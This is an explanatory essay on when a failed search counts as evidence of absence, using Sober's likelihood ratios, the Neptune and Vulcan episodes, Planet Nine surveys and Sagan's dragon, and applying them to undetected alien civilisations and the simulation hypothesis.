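# Whether undetected civilisations and a simulated universe count as real but unproven

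## What absence of evidence shows

Astronomers have searched for signs of technology beyond the Earth since 1960, mostly by pointing radio telescopes at other stars, and have confirmed none. A technological civilisation elsewhere would still be fairly ordinary, consisting of living beings with machines, subject to the same physics as people on Earth. Humanity is one such civilisation, but nobody knows whether there is another.

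The simulation hypothesis is the claim that the stars, the Earth and everyone on it are parts of a computer simulation running on a machine in some more basic world. Nobody has detected that machine either. The idea owes much of its present standing to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that at least one of three claims must be true, only one of which is the simulation hypothesis.

People describe both ideas as "real but unproven". The phrase conflates three questions: whether the thing exists, how probable the evidence makes it, and how to act while nobody knows.

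### Existence, probability and action

Biologists knew the coelacanth, a large fish, only from fossils and believed that it had died out 65 million years ago. Then in 1938 a fisherman caught one (Cook, 2011). Living coelacanths were already real in 1937, although they were unproven and, on the evidence biologists then had, very improbable. Cook also discusses the dodo, which nobody has seen for three centuries. Living dodos are as unproven today as living coelacanths were in 1937, and they almost certainly do not exist.

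"Unproven" describes the evidence people have, not a weaker kind of existence, so it applies equally well to things that exist and things that don't. Somebody who calls aliens "real but unproven" claims both that aliens exist and that the evidence fails to establish it. These claims can both be true, as they were for living coelacanths before one was found in 1938. But anyone who accepts the second claim gives up the usual grounds for making the first.

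Probability allows finer answers than yes or no. A person's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their prior is their credence before they see a particular piece of evidence. Two people who start with different priors can end with different credences after the same failed search, even if neither has made a mistake.

Courts provide the clearest example of how deciding what to do differs from deciding what is true. A court that acquits for lack of evidence treats the defendant as innocent without having established innocence, largely because most legal systems hold that convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. Tuzet (2015) distinguishes what is true from what a court should treat as true. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* goes further, arguing that some arguments from missing evidence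 are sound as practical arguments even where nobody could expect the truth to have come out. The presumption of innocence is one such argument. It is not meant for estimating how likely a given defendant is to be guilty, and would be a poor guide to that.

### A slogan of uncertain origin

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is the stock reply to anyone who concludes from a failed search that there was nothing to find. The saying is much older than its use by the astronomers Carl Sagan and Martin Rees, whom writers have credited with it.

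In *The Empire of the Hittites*, a paper in the 1888 volume of the Victoria Institute's journal, the missionary William Wright came close to the modern wording when he wrote that "the absence of evidence is not evidence". Historians doubted the biblical story that Hittites had lived at Hebron, in southern Palestine, because Egyptian inscriptions hardly mention any there. Wright replied that the inscriptions recorded military campaigns, and that Egyptian armies had gone up the coast of Syria and inland to Megiddo and Kadesh, but not to Hebron. But a few pages later he argued that it would be strange if no Hittite writing survived, because the Hittites had literate neighbours and had once written out a treaty with Egypt on a silver tablet. In 1872 he had set out from Damascus to secure some undeciphered inscriptions at Hamah, which he took to be Hittite. The first edition of his book had eighteen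 plates of such inscriptions, and the second had twenty-seven. Wright evidently thought that a lack of evidence was informative only where evidence should be expected.

The full sentence appears in 1895, in an argument about foreign boulders scattered over England. Henry Howorth had proposed that Danish pirates brought some of them over as anchors. If a glacier had carried them, he asked, where was its terminal moraine, the bank of debris that a glacier piles up at its front? The geologist Thomas Sheppard answered that there was already a candidate for the moraine, and that its absence would not have disproved an ice sheet. In support, he quoted a remark by a fellow geologist, Dugald Bell. Goranson (2014) gives the passage in *absence of evidence*, a post to a linguists' mailing list. Brewer (2024), in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, reports that two years later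 Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some geologists held that the boulders had come on floating ice while the land lay under the sea. Bell objected that such a sea would have left traces in "innumerable localities all over the country". He found only a few doubtful ones and concluded that the sea had never been there.

Sagan made the slogan famous a century later by including it in a list of fallacies, under the appeal to ignorance. This is the argument that a claim must be true because nobody has proved it false, or false because nobody has proved it true. His examples included aliens, and his criticism applied to believers as well as doubters. Nobody has shown that flying saucers are not visiting the Earth, but it does not follow that they are. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, reads him as also holding that the failure to find intelligent life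 elsewhere is no evidence against it. Stephens notes that Sagan framed the fallacy in terms of strict deduction. Nobody can *deduce* that the galaxy is empty from searches that have found nothing. Cook similarly says that the slogan would be correct with "proof" in place of "evidence".

The Latin name for the appeal to ignorance, *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, comes from John Locke, who in 1690 used it in a narrower sense. ICAR's *Ignorance*, an encyclopaedia entry, quotes his definition, in which a debater demands that the opponent either accept the proof offered or produce a better one. Locke objected that "because I know not a better" is no reason to accept the other person's view. The move is still common in arguments about simulations, which often rely on the claim that "you can't show that we aren't in one". Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot raises the related problems of who ought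 to produce evidence first and what to make of claims that no observation could refute. Hinton's *On Arguments from Ignorance* (2018) distinguishes Locke's sense from later ones, and the deductive fallacy from reasoning that is merely defeasible, meaning reasonable until something better turns up.

Defeasible arguments from absence of evidence are often good. In *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995), the philosopher Douglas Walton examined when they are reasonable and when they are fallacies, and two of his examples show the difference. Someone sitting under a tin roof hears no drumming and concludes that it is not raining. Someone on Earth hears no storm on Jupiter and concludes that Jupiter has no storm. The inference about the rain works because of an extra premise, "if it were raining, I would hear it". The equivalent premise for Jupiter is false, since a storm there would be inaudible on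 Earth however violent it was.

Walton's extra premise is all or nothing, but most searches fall in between. Rain can be too light to hear, and a telescope may cover only a tenth of the sky. In such cases, we need a little probability to work out how strongly a failed search counts as evidence of absence.

### How much a failed search is worth

The philosopher Elliott Sober published the standard treatment of absence of evidence in 2009, using fossils as his example. Suppose an expedition digs for fossils of a creature intermediate between two living species, which may or may not share a common ancestor. Such a fossil is a trace, an effect that a thing would leave if it existed. If the expedition finds none, how strongly should that count against common ancestry?

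Sober relied on the law of likelihood, the statistical principle that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the observation is on one hypothesis than on its rival. The calculation needs two probabilities. The detection probability, *a*, is the chance that somebody would have found a trace by now if there were one. The second, *q*, is the chance that the trace would exist even if the rival hypothesis were true.

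1. On common ancestry, assuming that species change gradually, intermediates certainly existed. The chance of finding one is *a*, so the chance of finding nothing is 1 − *a*.
2. On separate ancestry, an intermediate existed with probability *q*, and the expedition finds it with probability *qa*. The chance of finding nothing is 1 − *qa*.
3. Dividing the second chance by the first gives the likelihood ratio in favour of separate ancestry: (1 − *qa*) / (1 − *a*).

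This argument assumes that nobody mistakes something else for the trace, and that an existing fossil is equally easy to find whichever hypothesis is true. Sober granted that the second assumption is a simplification, because common ancestry would probably have produced more intermediates, which would have made them easier to find.

As long as *a* is above 0 and *q* is below 1, the ratio is greater than 1. Finding nothing therefore always counts to some degree against the hypothesis that predicted the trace, so the slogan is false if read literally. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls the general point the "risk principle": if one result of an experiment would support a hypothesis, then failing to get that result must count against it. If a radio signal from another star would be evidence for aliens, then detecting none is some evidence against them.

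The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when the trace could not exist without the thing sought, so that *q* = 0 and the ratio becomes 1 / (1 − *a*). Dividing the prior odds on existence by this ratio gives the new odds, which can then be converted to a credence. A search with *a* = 0.95 gives a ratio of 20, so even odds fall to 1 to 20, which is a credence of 1/21, or about 5%. With *a* = 0.01, the ratio is about 1.01 and the credence falls from 50% to about 49.7%. With *a* = 0, it stays at 50%. The table repeats the calculation for a sceptic who starts at 10% and a believer who starts at 90%.

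| Detection probability *a* | Likelihood ratio against existence | Credence afterwards, from 10% | From 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.6% | 4.8% | 31.0% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 5.3% | 33.3% | 81.8% |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 9.9% | 49.7% | 89.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Walton's rain belongs near the top of the table and his storm on Jupiter in the bottom row. Bell's missing sea had a high *a*, since a sea that covered the country would have left marks nearly everywhere. The Hittites of Hebron had a very low *a*. Even after an excellent search finds nothing, the believer in the right-hand column still puts the probability at 31%, and the search itself cannot show that starting at 90% was wrong.

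In this model, the detection probability *a* affects the strength of the evidence from a failed search but not from a find. If the expedition finds an intermediate, the likelihood ratio in favour of common ancestry is *a* divided by *qa*, which is 1/*q*. With *q* = 0.1, a find favours common ancestry by a factor of 10, however thorough the search was. A failed search with *a* = 0.01 favours separate ancestry by a factor of only 1.009. According to Sober, the slogan survives because the failure of a search that had little chance of success makes so small a difference that people can harmlessly say it makes none.

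Weak evidence from many failed searches can add up. If something exists and each of 300 searches has a 1% chance of finding it, the chance that they all fail is about 5%, so together they are worth as much as one search with a 95% chance of success (*a* = 0.95). This calculation assumes that the searches fail independently. If they all listen on the same wrong frequency, they are no better than one search.

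The model also has to change for aliens. Sober's fossil hypothesis guaranteed a trace, but "there is another civilisation in the galaxy" does not, because a civilisation might never build a transmitter. If a civilisation would leave the trace in question with probability *r*, the ratio becomes (1 − *qa*) / (1 − *ra*), and *r* limits how strongly a search that finds nothing can count against the hypothesis. For example, if only one civilisation in ten would ever send radio signals, a perfect search that detected nothing would lower a credence of 50% in a single such civilisation to no less than 47.4%. Better telescopes raise *a* but not *r*, which depends on what aliens are like.

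If a simulation would be good enough that nobody inside could notice a fault, the probability of detecting it is 0, and the ordinary look of the world is not evidence for or against the simulation hypothesis. If careless programmers would leave visible faults, the absence of faults is evidence against a carelessly programmed simulation, and only to that extent against being in a simulation at all.

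Stephens gives three conditions for an absence to count as evidence. The person must not already be certain, the trace must be more probable if the thing exists than if it does not, and the person must take into account everything else he or she knows. Stephens's example is a cabin in the snow. The lack of bear tracks outside is evidence that no bear has come by, unless a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying there. The snow would then be smooth whether or not a bear had come, so it would not be evidence either way. A civilisation that hides, or a simulator who repairs faults before anyone sees them, would have the same effect as the friend. Neither is impossible, but each is an extra supposition with its own probability, and a person who adds one only after the search has failed is protecting the original claim by making it more complicated.

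Stephens also requires that someone has actually searched. If nobody has looked for a drug's side effects, the lack of reports is not even slight evidence that the drug is safe. The same applies to a trial too small to detect the effect. Statisticians call a trial's chance of detecting a real effect its power, which corresponds to *a* here. Stephens concludes that SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, has really searched, so its failure is evidence against intelligent life elsewhere. He is right that it counts against such life, but he concedes that his argument doesn't show how strongly, which is the main question if SETI's *a* is very small, as it may well be.

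### Objective evidence, and evidence as a guide to research

In his reply to Sober, Strevens accepts the mathematics but still tries to defend the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". He proposes that scientists who use it mean that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence, that is, evidence whose weight different investigators can agree on. He points out that they do not seem to mean that absence of evidence is usually rather weak evidence of absence.

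His reason is that scientists can't agree on *a*, the chance that a dig would have turned up an intermediate fossil. That chance depends on where the animal lived, what ate it, whether its bones settled in the right kind of mud, and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Everyone will agree that finding a fossil settles that the animal existed, however unlikely they thought the find, because an animal that never existed can't leave one. After a failed dig, they agree only that the result counts somewhat against the animal's existence. Without an agreed *a*, they have no agreed way to decide whether the animal never lived or nobody has dug nearly enough.

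Strevens acknowledges that, on this view, no amount of fruitless searching would be scientific evidence that a thing does not exist, unless the search covered everywhere the thing could be. He says he is interpreting the slogan, not defending it, and allows that the view may "go a little too far".

Strevens's complaint about objectivity does go too far, because people can disagree about a search's chance of success and still reach similar conclusions. Suppose that two scientists start from even odds that a thing is there, and a search doesn't find it. If one puts *a*, the chance that the search would have found the thing if it were there, at 90% and the other puts it at 99%, their credences fall to about 9% and 1%. Both think the thing is probably not there. *You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) gives the everyday example of a person who looks for keys on a bookshelf, sees only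 books, and concludes that the keys are somewhere else. No one needs an exact figure for the chance of overlooking them. But if the two scientists put *a* at 1% and 90%, they finish at 49.7% and 9%, and Strevens's complaint is fair. He himself says that objectivity comes in degrees, so it is better to ask how much people disagree about *a* in a particular case.

Radio astronomers searching for aliens can measure how faint a signal their receiver would have caught and agree on a limit to how common such signals are. They have no comparable way to measure how many civilisations would send one. A failed search is therefore fairly objective evidence about signals, but what it shows about civilisations depends much more on personal judgement.

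Brewer takes the opposite approach to the slogan, arguing that scientists are sometimes right to treat an absence as evidence even when they had little reason to expect a find. His example is the start of plate tectonics, the slow movement of the Earth's crust in separate plates. Geologists' proposed dates differ by billions of years. Certain rocks, including blueschist and some formed under extreme pressure, seem to form only where plates collide or slide under one another. With a few doubtful exceptions, they appear in the geological record only after the start of the Neoproterozoic, about a billion years ago. The geologist Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate tectonics began then. His opponents reply that older blueschist may have eroded away or been destroyed because a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster, or that plates may have moved earlier without making blueschist.

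Rocks that old are often lost, so on Sober's model their absence would seem to be weak evidence. Brewer answers that Stern's inference was still worth making because it gave geologists a framework for further work. Those who accept the inference have to ask whether the rocks would have survived, while its critics have to explain where the rocks went. Under what Brewer calls the Pragmatic View, scientists should provisionally act as if the absence of evidence for something showed that it was not there.

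This is a convincing description of how research starts, and the failure to detect other civilisations has similarly prompted many proposed explanations. It is weaker as an account of evidence. Acting as if a hypothesis were true, in order to see what follows, is a decision about what to do, and it doesn't change the likelihood ratio. Stern's own arguments are attempts to raise *a*. He argues, for instance, that erosion affects the different rocks differently, so heavy losses would have scrambled the pattern in which they occur together, and the pattern is intact. If he is right, the rocks probably would have survived, and their absence is strong evidence on Sober's terms. Researchers also probably don't have to act as if plate tectonics began late in order to do this work. A geologist who keeps an open mind about the date has just as good a reason to find out whether blueschist survives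 for two billion years, because the answer determines how strong the evidence from the missing rocks is.

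## Neptune and Vulcan, two planets inferred before anyone saw them

Geologists cannot go back a billion years to see how much blueschist there was, but astronomers who suspect a planet exists can usually point a telescope at the right part of the sky. In the nineteenth century they did this for two planets that the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had inferred by the same method. They found Neptune within an hour, but searched for Vulcan for half a century without finding it, because it does not exist.

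### Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Earlier astronomers had recorded it seventeen times and taken it for a star, and no single orbit would fit both their positions and the newer ones. Astronomers suggested that the old observations were bad, that a comet had struck Uranus, that some thin medium was slowing it down, or that it had a massive moon. None of these explanations fit the data. The remaining possibilities were that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun or that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus.

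Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law of gravity. He subtracted the pull of Jupiter and Saturn from the motion of Uranus and worked backwards from the remainder to a planet that would produce it. This took some guesswork. He assumed that the planet moved in the same plane as the others and began by placing it 38 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, following a numerical pattern in the spacing of the known planets. (Neptune's real distance is about 30.)

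Le Verrier presented his predicted position on 31 August 1846 and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. On 23 September Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, compared the sky with a new star chart and found a point of light that was not on it. According to the American Physical Society (APS), the search took less than an hour, and Neptune was within one degree of the predicted position. By the next night it had moved, as a planet would.

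James Challis had been searching for the same planet from Cambridge since 29 July, and had recorded it three times without recognising it. His failure to report a planet was therefore only weak evidence that none existed.

### Vulcan

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse whose perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, slowly advances around the Sun. In 1859 Le Verrier announced that the pull of the other planets accounted for 527 arcseconds of this advance per century, but that observations showed 38 more. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, so the excess would take about 9,500 years to add up to one degree. The excess was real, and in 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb corrected the figure to 43 arcseconds. According to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, astronomers welcomed the anomaly because it promised a discovery.

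Le Verrier was at first sceptical that a single planet was responsible. According to *A special centennial*, a history of the episode (Sheehan and Misch, 2016), he reasoned that a planet at 0.17 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would need about the mass of Mercury to produce the effect, and would outshine Mercury. Astronomers should have seen it during total eclipses, when the Moon blocks the Sun's glare, and as a dark spot when it crossed the Sun's face. He judged that they would probably have noticed a single planet even without deliberately looking for one, so he thought a ring of small bodies more likely.

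Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had watched a small dark spot cross the Sun on 26 March 1859. Le Verrier went to his village, questioned him and was convinced. He calculated an orbit and named the planet Vulcan. Nobody saw Lescarbault's object again. Another astronomer, Emmanuel Liais, who was hostile to Le Verrier, said he had been observing the Sun from Brazil at that moment and had noticed nothing unusual.

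At the start of 1860, the case for Vulcan resembled the case for Neptune in the summer of 1846. Each time, Le Verrier had an effect that the known planets did not explain, a specific cause that would explain it, and a place to look. Someone had even reported seeing Vulcan. MacTutor, an archive of the history of mathematics, gives Le Verrier's reputation as one reason people trusted the Vulcan explanation.

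The main searches took place during eclipses:

| Year | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1860, 1868, 1869 | Observers at eclipses in Spain, India and North America | Nothing |
| 1878 | James Watson in Wyoming and Lewis Swift in Denver, with small telescopes | Reports of unknown objects, in positions that did not agree |
| 1883 | Edward Holden in the South Pacific, with a 6-inch telescope | Nothing |
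| 1901 | Lick Observatory's purpose-built camera in Sumatra, covering a strip 36° long | Spoiled by cloud |
| 1905 | Three sets of Lick cameras in Labrador, Spain and Egypt | Spoiled by cloud and dust |
| 1908 | Lick cameras on Flint Island in the Pacific | 300 stars, all already known |

Watson had memorised the stars near the Sun, but his telescope lacked the usual scales for reading positions, so he marked them in pencil on cardboard circles. After he and Swift corrected their figures, their reports together implied four new planets, though they had more probably seen none. Watson's rival Christian Peters argued that the hurried pencil marks were inaccurate and that Watson had seen two ordinary stars in the constellation Cancer. Watson still spent several thousand dollars of his own money on an underground telescope meant to find Vulcan in daylight, but died before it was ready. Holden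 finished it, but nobody ever saw even a star through it, so its failure to find Vulcan was not evidence against the planet.

A failed search during one eclipse could not rule Vulcan out, because the planet might have been behind the Sun or lost in its glare. By the next eclipse it would have moved, so the searches were fairly independent. If the failed searches of 1860, 1868, 1869 and 1883 each had only an even chance of detecting Vulcan, the chance that all four would miss it was 1 in 16. Together, they had about a 94% chance of detecting it.

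The photographs of 1908 improved on this because they did not rely on anyone's memory or hurried observation, and the known stars on them showed how faint an object they could record. That limit was the ninth magnitude, about forty times fainter than the star Swift reported. A planet brighter than Mercury would have been obvious unless it was hidden.

Holden declared the non-existence of Vulcan "definitely settled" in 1883, and after 1908 the director of Lick agreed that no more observations were needed. Neither of them could explain Mercury's orbit. Brown and Key use the search for Vulcan as a scientific counterpart to their keys on the bookshelf, and it is a good example because it shows that astronomers could rule out one explanation without having a better one. Searches for bright points of light could not exclude every version of that explanation, such as Hugo von Seeliger's 1896 suggestion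 that clouds of small particles around the Sun were responsible. Much later, cameras on NASA's STEREO spacecraft found no bodies larger than 5.7 kilometres across in the region.

Others tried changing the law of gravity. Newton's force falls off with the square of the distance, and in 1894 Asaph Hall proposed raising the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016. This accounted for Mercury's orbit but gave the wrong motion for the Moon. In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated Mercury's orbit from general relativity, his new theory in which matter curves space and time, and got the missing 43 arcseconds. He had nothing to adjust, while believers in Vulcan could choose its mass and distance to fit whatever excess astronomers measured. Einstein's result was therefore much more impressive than Vulcan's fit.

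An unseen body or a mistaken law of gravity could have explained the motions of both Uranus and Mercury. The unseen body turned out to be right for Uranus and the mistaken law for Mercury, but Le Verrier could not have known this from the form of his reasoning. The evidence was never quite equal, though. Neptune is too faint to see with the naked eye and looks like a star in a small telescope, so it was unsurprising that nobody had noticed it, whereas Vulcan should have been conspicuous. Le Verrier saw this problem in 1859 but set it aside because of one doctor's letter.

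### Unobserved and unobservable

Before astronomers looked for them, Neptune and Vulcan could both be called hypothetical, even though Neptune was already pulling on Uranus and Vulcan did not exist.

Philosophers of science disagree about how far evidence can support beliefs about things nobody has seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* sets out the two main positions in Bas van Fraassen's words. According to scientific realism, science aims at "a literally true story of what the world is like", and to accept a theory is to believe that it is true. Van Fraassen's own view, constructive empiricism, is that science aims at truth only about what is observable. On this view, someone can accept the theory of electrons, use it and build a research programme on it while believing only that it gets the observable facts right. *Constructive Empiricism and Anti-Realism*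 (1988) summarises the view as holding that we should be agnostic about the electrons themselves.

This agnosticism is easily misapplied to planets and aliens. Something is observable if somebody could observe it in the right circumstances, even if nobody has. Neptune was observable in 1845, Vulcan would have been if it had existed, and an alien civilisation would be to anyone close enough. Constructive empiricism therefore gives no special reason to suspend judgement about aliens. The machine running a simulated universe is a harder case, because there may be nowhere inside the simulation from which anybody could observe it.

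Sober, whose account of failed searches relies on the law of likelihood, replies that evidence depends on what people have actually observed, not on whether the thing being investigated is observable. The plates of 1908 count against Vulcan whether or not a human eye could have seen it, and physicists can compare theories about electrons in the same way. The same observations will favour the same theory for a realist, who asks which theory is true, and for a constructive empiricist, who asks which is right about observable things.

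Sober's argument is stronger on the question of evidence, although his method only compares theories. It does not show that the better-supported theory is probably true, and it cannot choose between theories that make all our observations equally probable. Dellsén (2024) argues against van Fraassen in *Expanding the Empirical Realm* that if scientists wanted only theories that fit the observable facts, they would have little reason to extend what they can observe, since doing so could only expose a satisfactory theory to failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that constructive empiricism has few adherents but remains very influential.

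### Planet Nine

In 2016 Konstantin Batygin and Michael Brown used reasoning much like Le Verrier's to propose a planet of about ten Earth masses far beyond Neptune, which would explain why the orbits of the most distant known icy bodies seem to line up. Nobody had found it by the end of November 2026, as Cooper (2026) reports in *Astronomers uncover new evidence in the hunt for a missing planet*.

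Astronomers agreed that Mercury's orbit needed explaining, but they disagree about whether the clustered orbits attributed to Planet Nine are really clustered. Surveys find distant bodies only where they look, so a few surveys of limited areas can make scattered orbits seem clustered. Taylor, Fonseca and Glaser (2026) review the dispute in *Constraining Planet Nine with Pulsar Timing*. After allowing for survey bias, Brown and Batygin put the chance that evenly spread orbits would look this clustered at 0.2%, later revised to 0.4%. The chance that there is no planet is a different figure, which also depends on how likely the planet was before this evidence and on rival causes, such as a star that passed close to the young solar system. Two other teams analysed the biases of particular surveys and found no evidence of clustering. Some recently discovered bodies also fit the Planet Nine hypothesis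 badly. In most simulations that include the planet as Brown and Batygin described it in 2021, it ejects one of these bodies, 2017 OF201, from the solar system. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the debate has "largely stalled" because too few distant bodies are known.

A proposed independent test uses pulsars, which are spinning stars whose pulses arrive at very regular intervals. A distant planet would shift the solar system's centre of mass, and this would slightly change the pulses' arrival times. When tried on Uranus and Neptune, the method gave masses consistent with the accepted ones.

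Direct searches have gone further, and here astronomers can measure the detection probability instead of guessing it. Belyakov, Bernardinelli and Brown (2022), in *Limits on the Detection of Planet Nine in the Dark Energy Survey*, simulated 100,000 possible versions of the planet. Of these, 11,709 crossed the survey area, and the survey would have detected 87% of those, or about 10% of all the simulated planets. Brown, Holman and Batygin (2024), in *A Pan-STARRS1 Search for Planet Nine*, combined this survey with two others and ruled out 78% of the possibilities. If the simulated orbits fairly represent where the planet might be, the detection probability *a* is 0.78. Someone who was 50% confident that the planet exists should then drop to 18%, and someone who was 90% confident should drop to 66%.

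Holman, Napier and Kurlander (2025), in *A Pan-STARRS Search for Distant Planets*, also found no planet, though their search worked well enough to identify 692 other solar system objects. Most of the places where the planet could still be are in the crowded star fields of the Milky Way's plane. These results apply to the planet that Brown and Batygin predicted in 2021. Other astronomers have since proposed planets to which the 78% does not apply. Lykawka, Bernardinelli and Horner (2026), in *Signatures of an Earth-class Planet in the Distant Solar System*, propose one with only one or two Earth masses. In their simulations it reproduces several groups of distant bodies that models without an extra planet do not, although the orbit sizes still do not match the observations well.

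The News International's *First possible evidence of Planet Nine found in infrared data* (2026) also reports a possible sighting, based on two infrared surveys made 23 years apart. Software found 13 pairs of sources that might each be one slow-moving object, and only one pair passed a manual check. Two positions are not enough to determine an orbit, so for now this candidate deserves about as much confidence as Lescarbault's spot did.

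The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should provide a better test. *2026 ED138* (2026) reports a large icy body from a search of early Rubin data that reached about two magnitudes fainter than most earlier searches. But the object is absent from Rubin's catalogues for most of the visits whose images show it, rather as Challis missed Neptune. According to Space Daily's *Konstantin Batygin said in June 2026* (2026), Batygin expects Rubin's discoveries to test every line of evidence for the planet, and perhaps to reveal it or show that the orbital pattern was never real. The pattern could also be real but caused by something other than a planet, as happened with Mercury.

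## Russell's teapot and Sagan's dragon

Proponents of Planet Nine have to estimate its mass and orbit, so a good enough survey can count against their claim. Bertrand Russell, by contrast, imagined a teapot orbiting the Sun that no survey of his day could have found. He described it in an article that the London magazine *Illustrated* commissioned in 1952 to open a series on religion. The magazine never printed it, and nobody knows why.

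In *Is There a God?*, Russell (1952) complained that religious people often talk as if sceptics had to disprove a doctrine, when its supporters ought to prove it. He imagined claiming that a china teapot was orbiting the Sun between the Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove this if he added that the teapot was too small for the best telescopes to see. But if he then said that nobody should doubt the claim because nobody could disprove it, people would rightly think he was talking nonsense. Russell added that if ancient books mentioned the teapot and children learned about it every Sunday, people would think the doubters eccentric, even though there would be no more evidence for it.

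Adler (1998), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, breaks the reasoning Russell mocked into steps: nobody has proved the claim false, so it is possible, so it is reasonable to believe it. Adler attributes much of the argument's appeal to ambiguous uses of "possible". The teapot is possible in the sense that nobody can strictly rule it out, but that does not make it likely enough to believe.

### The dragon's retreat

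In *The Dragon In My Garage*, a chapter of a book first published in 1995, Sagan (1997) imagines telling a visitor that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. The visitor looks in and sees a ladder, empty paint cans and an old tricycle. Sagan explains that the dragon is invisible. The visitor suggests spreading flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but this dragon floats. An infrared sensor would pick up the fire, but the fire gives off no heat. Spray paint would show the dragon's outline, but the dragon has no body for the paint to stick to.

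Each reply removes a trace that the dragon would have left. An ordinary dragon in a garage would have a detection probability *a* of nearly 1, because anyone who looked would see it. By the last reply, *a* is 0. The garage would then look the same with or without the dragon, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and no search can count for or against the dragon Sagan ends up describing.

When a believer adds a condition to protect a claim from the evidence, the probability of the whole claim can fall or stay the same, but it cannot rise. This is because the probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first, and the second number is never more than 1.

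Suppose the visitor starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that there is a dragon of some kind. The table uses invented figures for the share of dragons not yet ruled out that would have each new property, and assumes that each test would certainly reveal any dragon without it.

| Test | Sagan's reply | Share of remaining dragons with this property | Credence in any dragon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
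| None yet | | | 1 in 1,000 |
| Look inside | It is invisible | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Flour on the floor | It floats | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Infrared sensor | Its fire is heatless | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Spray paint | It has no body | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2,000,000 |

Other guesses would change these figures, but no guess could make the last column rise. The probability of a dragon with all four properties was about 1 in 2 million before the visitor opened the door, and it is about the same at the end. The tests eliminated the more ordinary dragons, which held nearly all the probability of the original claim. Someone who began 90% sure of a dragon and accepted the same shares would finish at about 0.45%.

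A believer would avoid this fall if he had held from the start that the dragon was invisible, floating, heatless and bodiless. But then he would have been 90% confident in a very particular creature, and the visitor would want to know where that confidence came from. Sagan himself asks what convinced the believer if no physical test applies.

Sagan also imagines the tests succeeding. Footprints appear in the flour as the visitor watches, the sensor goes off the scale, and the paint reveals a jagged crest. Even a determined sceptic would have to admit that something was there. In a third version, several people report dragons in their garages and footprints turn up, but never while a sceptic is looking. One enthusiast shows a burnt finger, but he could have burnt it some other way, and somebody could have faked the footprints. Sagan recommends tentatively rejecting the dragon, staying open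 to new evidence, and wondering why so many sane people believe in it.

### What decides the matter when no test can

When *a* is 0, a person's credence stays at their prior however many searches are made, so the question becomes what the prior should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017) reports the philosopher Robin Le Poidevin's view that less specific claims are more probable before any evidence, because there are more ways for them to be true. Others think specificity is only one factor, and many would add simplicity.

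The usual rule of simplicity, Ockham's razor, is not to suppose that more things exist than are needed. The philosopher Michael Antony, in *Where's The Evidence?*, points out that the razor applies only once we can explain everything that needs explaining without the thing in dispute. It applies to Sagan's dragon because nothing in the garage needs a dragon to explain it. It was no argument against Neptune in 1845, because the motion of Uranus still needed explaining.

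An untestable claim also has many equally untestable alternatives. Sharlow, in *The End of the Teapot Argument for Atheism*, asks why Russell chose a teapot rather than a trellis, a seesaw or a breadbox. Someone who gave each of 100 such objects a 50% chance of being in orbit, because nobody could disprove it, would have to expect about 50 of them to be there.

The limit is stricter when rival claims exclude one another, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. In 1921 Russell observed that nobody could refute the idea that the world began five minutes ago, complete with people who "remember" an unreal past. The same is true of six minutes, or seven. At most one of these claims is true, so if there are 1,000 equally plausible versions, none can have a probability above 1 in 1,000. Each probability must be lower still if the ordinary view, that the past happened, has any chance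 of being true.

### Meaningless, unscientific, false or undecided

Some philosophers would refuse to give the final dragon any probability, because they would say that nobody had made a claim about it. According to verificationism, which the logical positivists developed in the 1920s and 1930s, a statement about the world is meaningful only if some possible observation would count for or against it. Sagan comes close to this when he asks "what does it mean to say that my dragon exists?" In 1950 the philosopher Antony Flew told a similar story about two explorers in a jungle clearing. One insists that a gardener tends it, and when fences and bloodhounds catch nobody, he says that the gardener is invisible and intangible. Both explorers now expect the same observations whatever test they try, so it is hard to see what they still disagree about.

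The claim that Sagan's dragon exists seems meaningful, since his visitor understands each reply well enough to devise the next test and can tell an undetectable dragon from an undetectable cat. Verificationism also seems meaningless by its own standard, because no observation appears to bear on whether it is true. The British positivist A. J. Ayer answered that he meant it as a definition, but other people can then define "meaningful" differently.

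In 1934 Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. His best reason was that a theory compatible with everything that might happen can't be used to predict what will. But he did not think unfalsifiable ideas were meaningless, and he pointed out that some of them, such as ancient atomism, had later developed into scientific theories.

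Popper accepted that his falsifiability criterion excludes bare claims that something exists somewhere from science. Nobody can falsify such a claim, because no search covers everywhere, even though a single find would establish it. "There is another civilisation in the universe" is a claim of this kind. Scientists can still test narrower versions, such as the claim that a transmitter of a given power is broadcasting on a given frequency from a particular star. Popper's criterion separates claims scientists can test from those they can't, but it does not settle what to believe about the untestable ones. Some critics call the simulation hypothesis pseudoscience, for example, but that does not show it is false.

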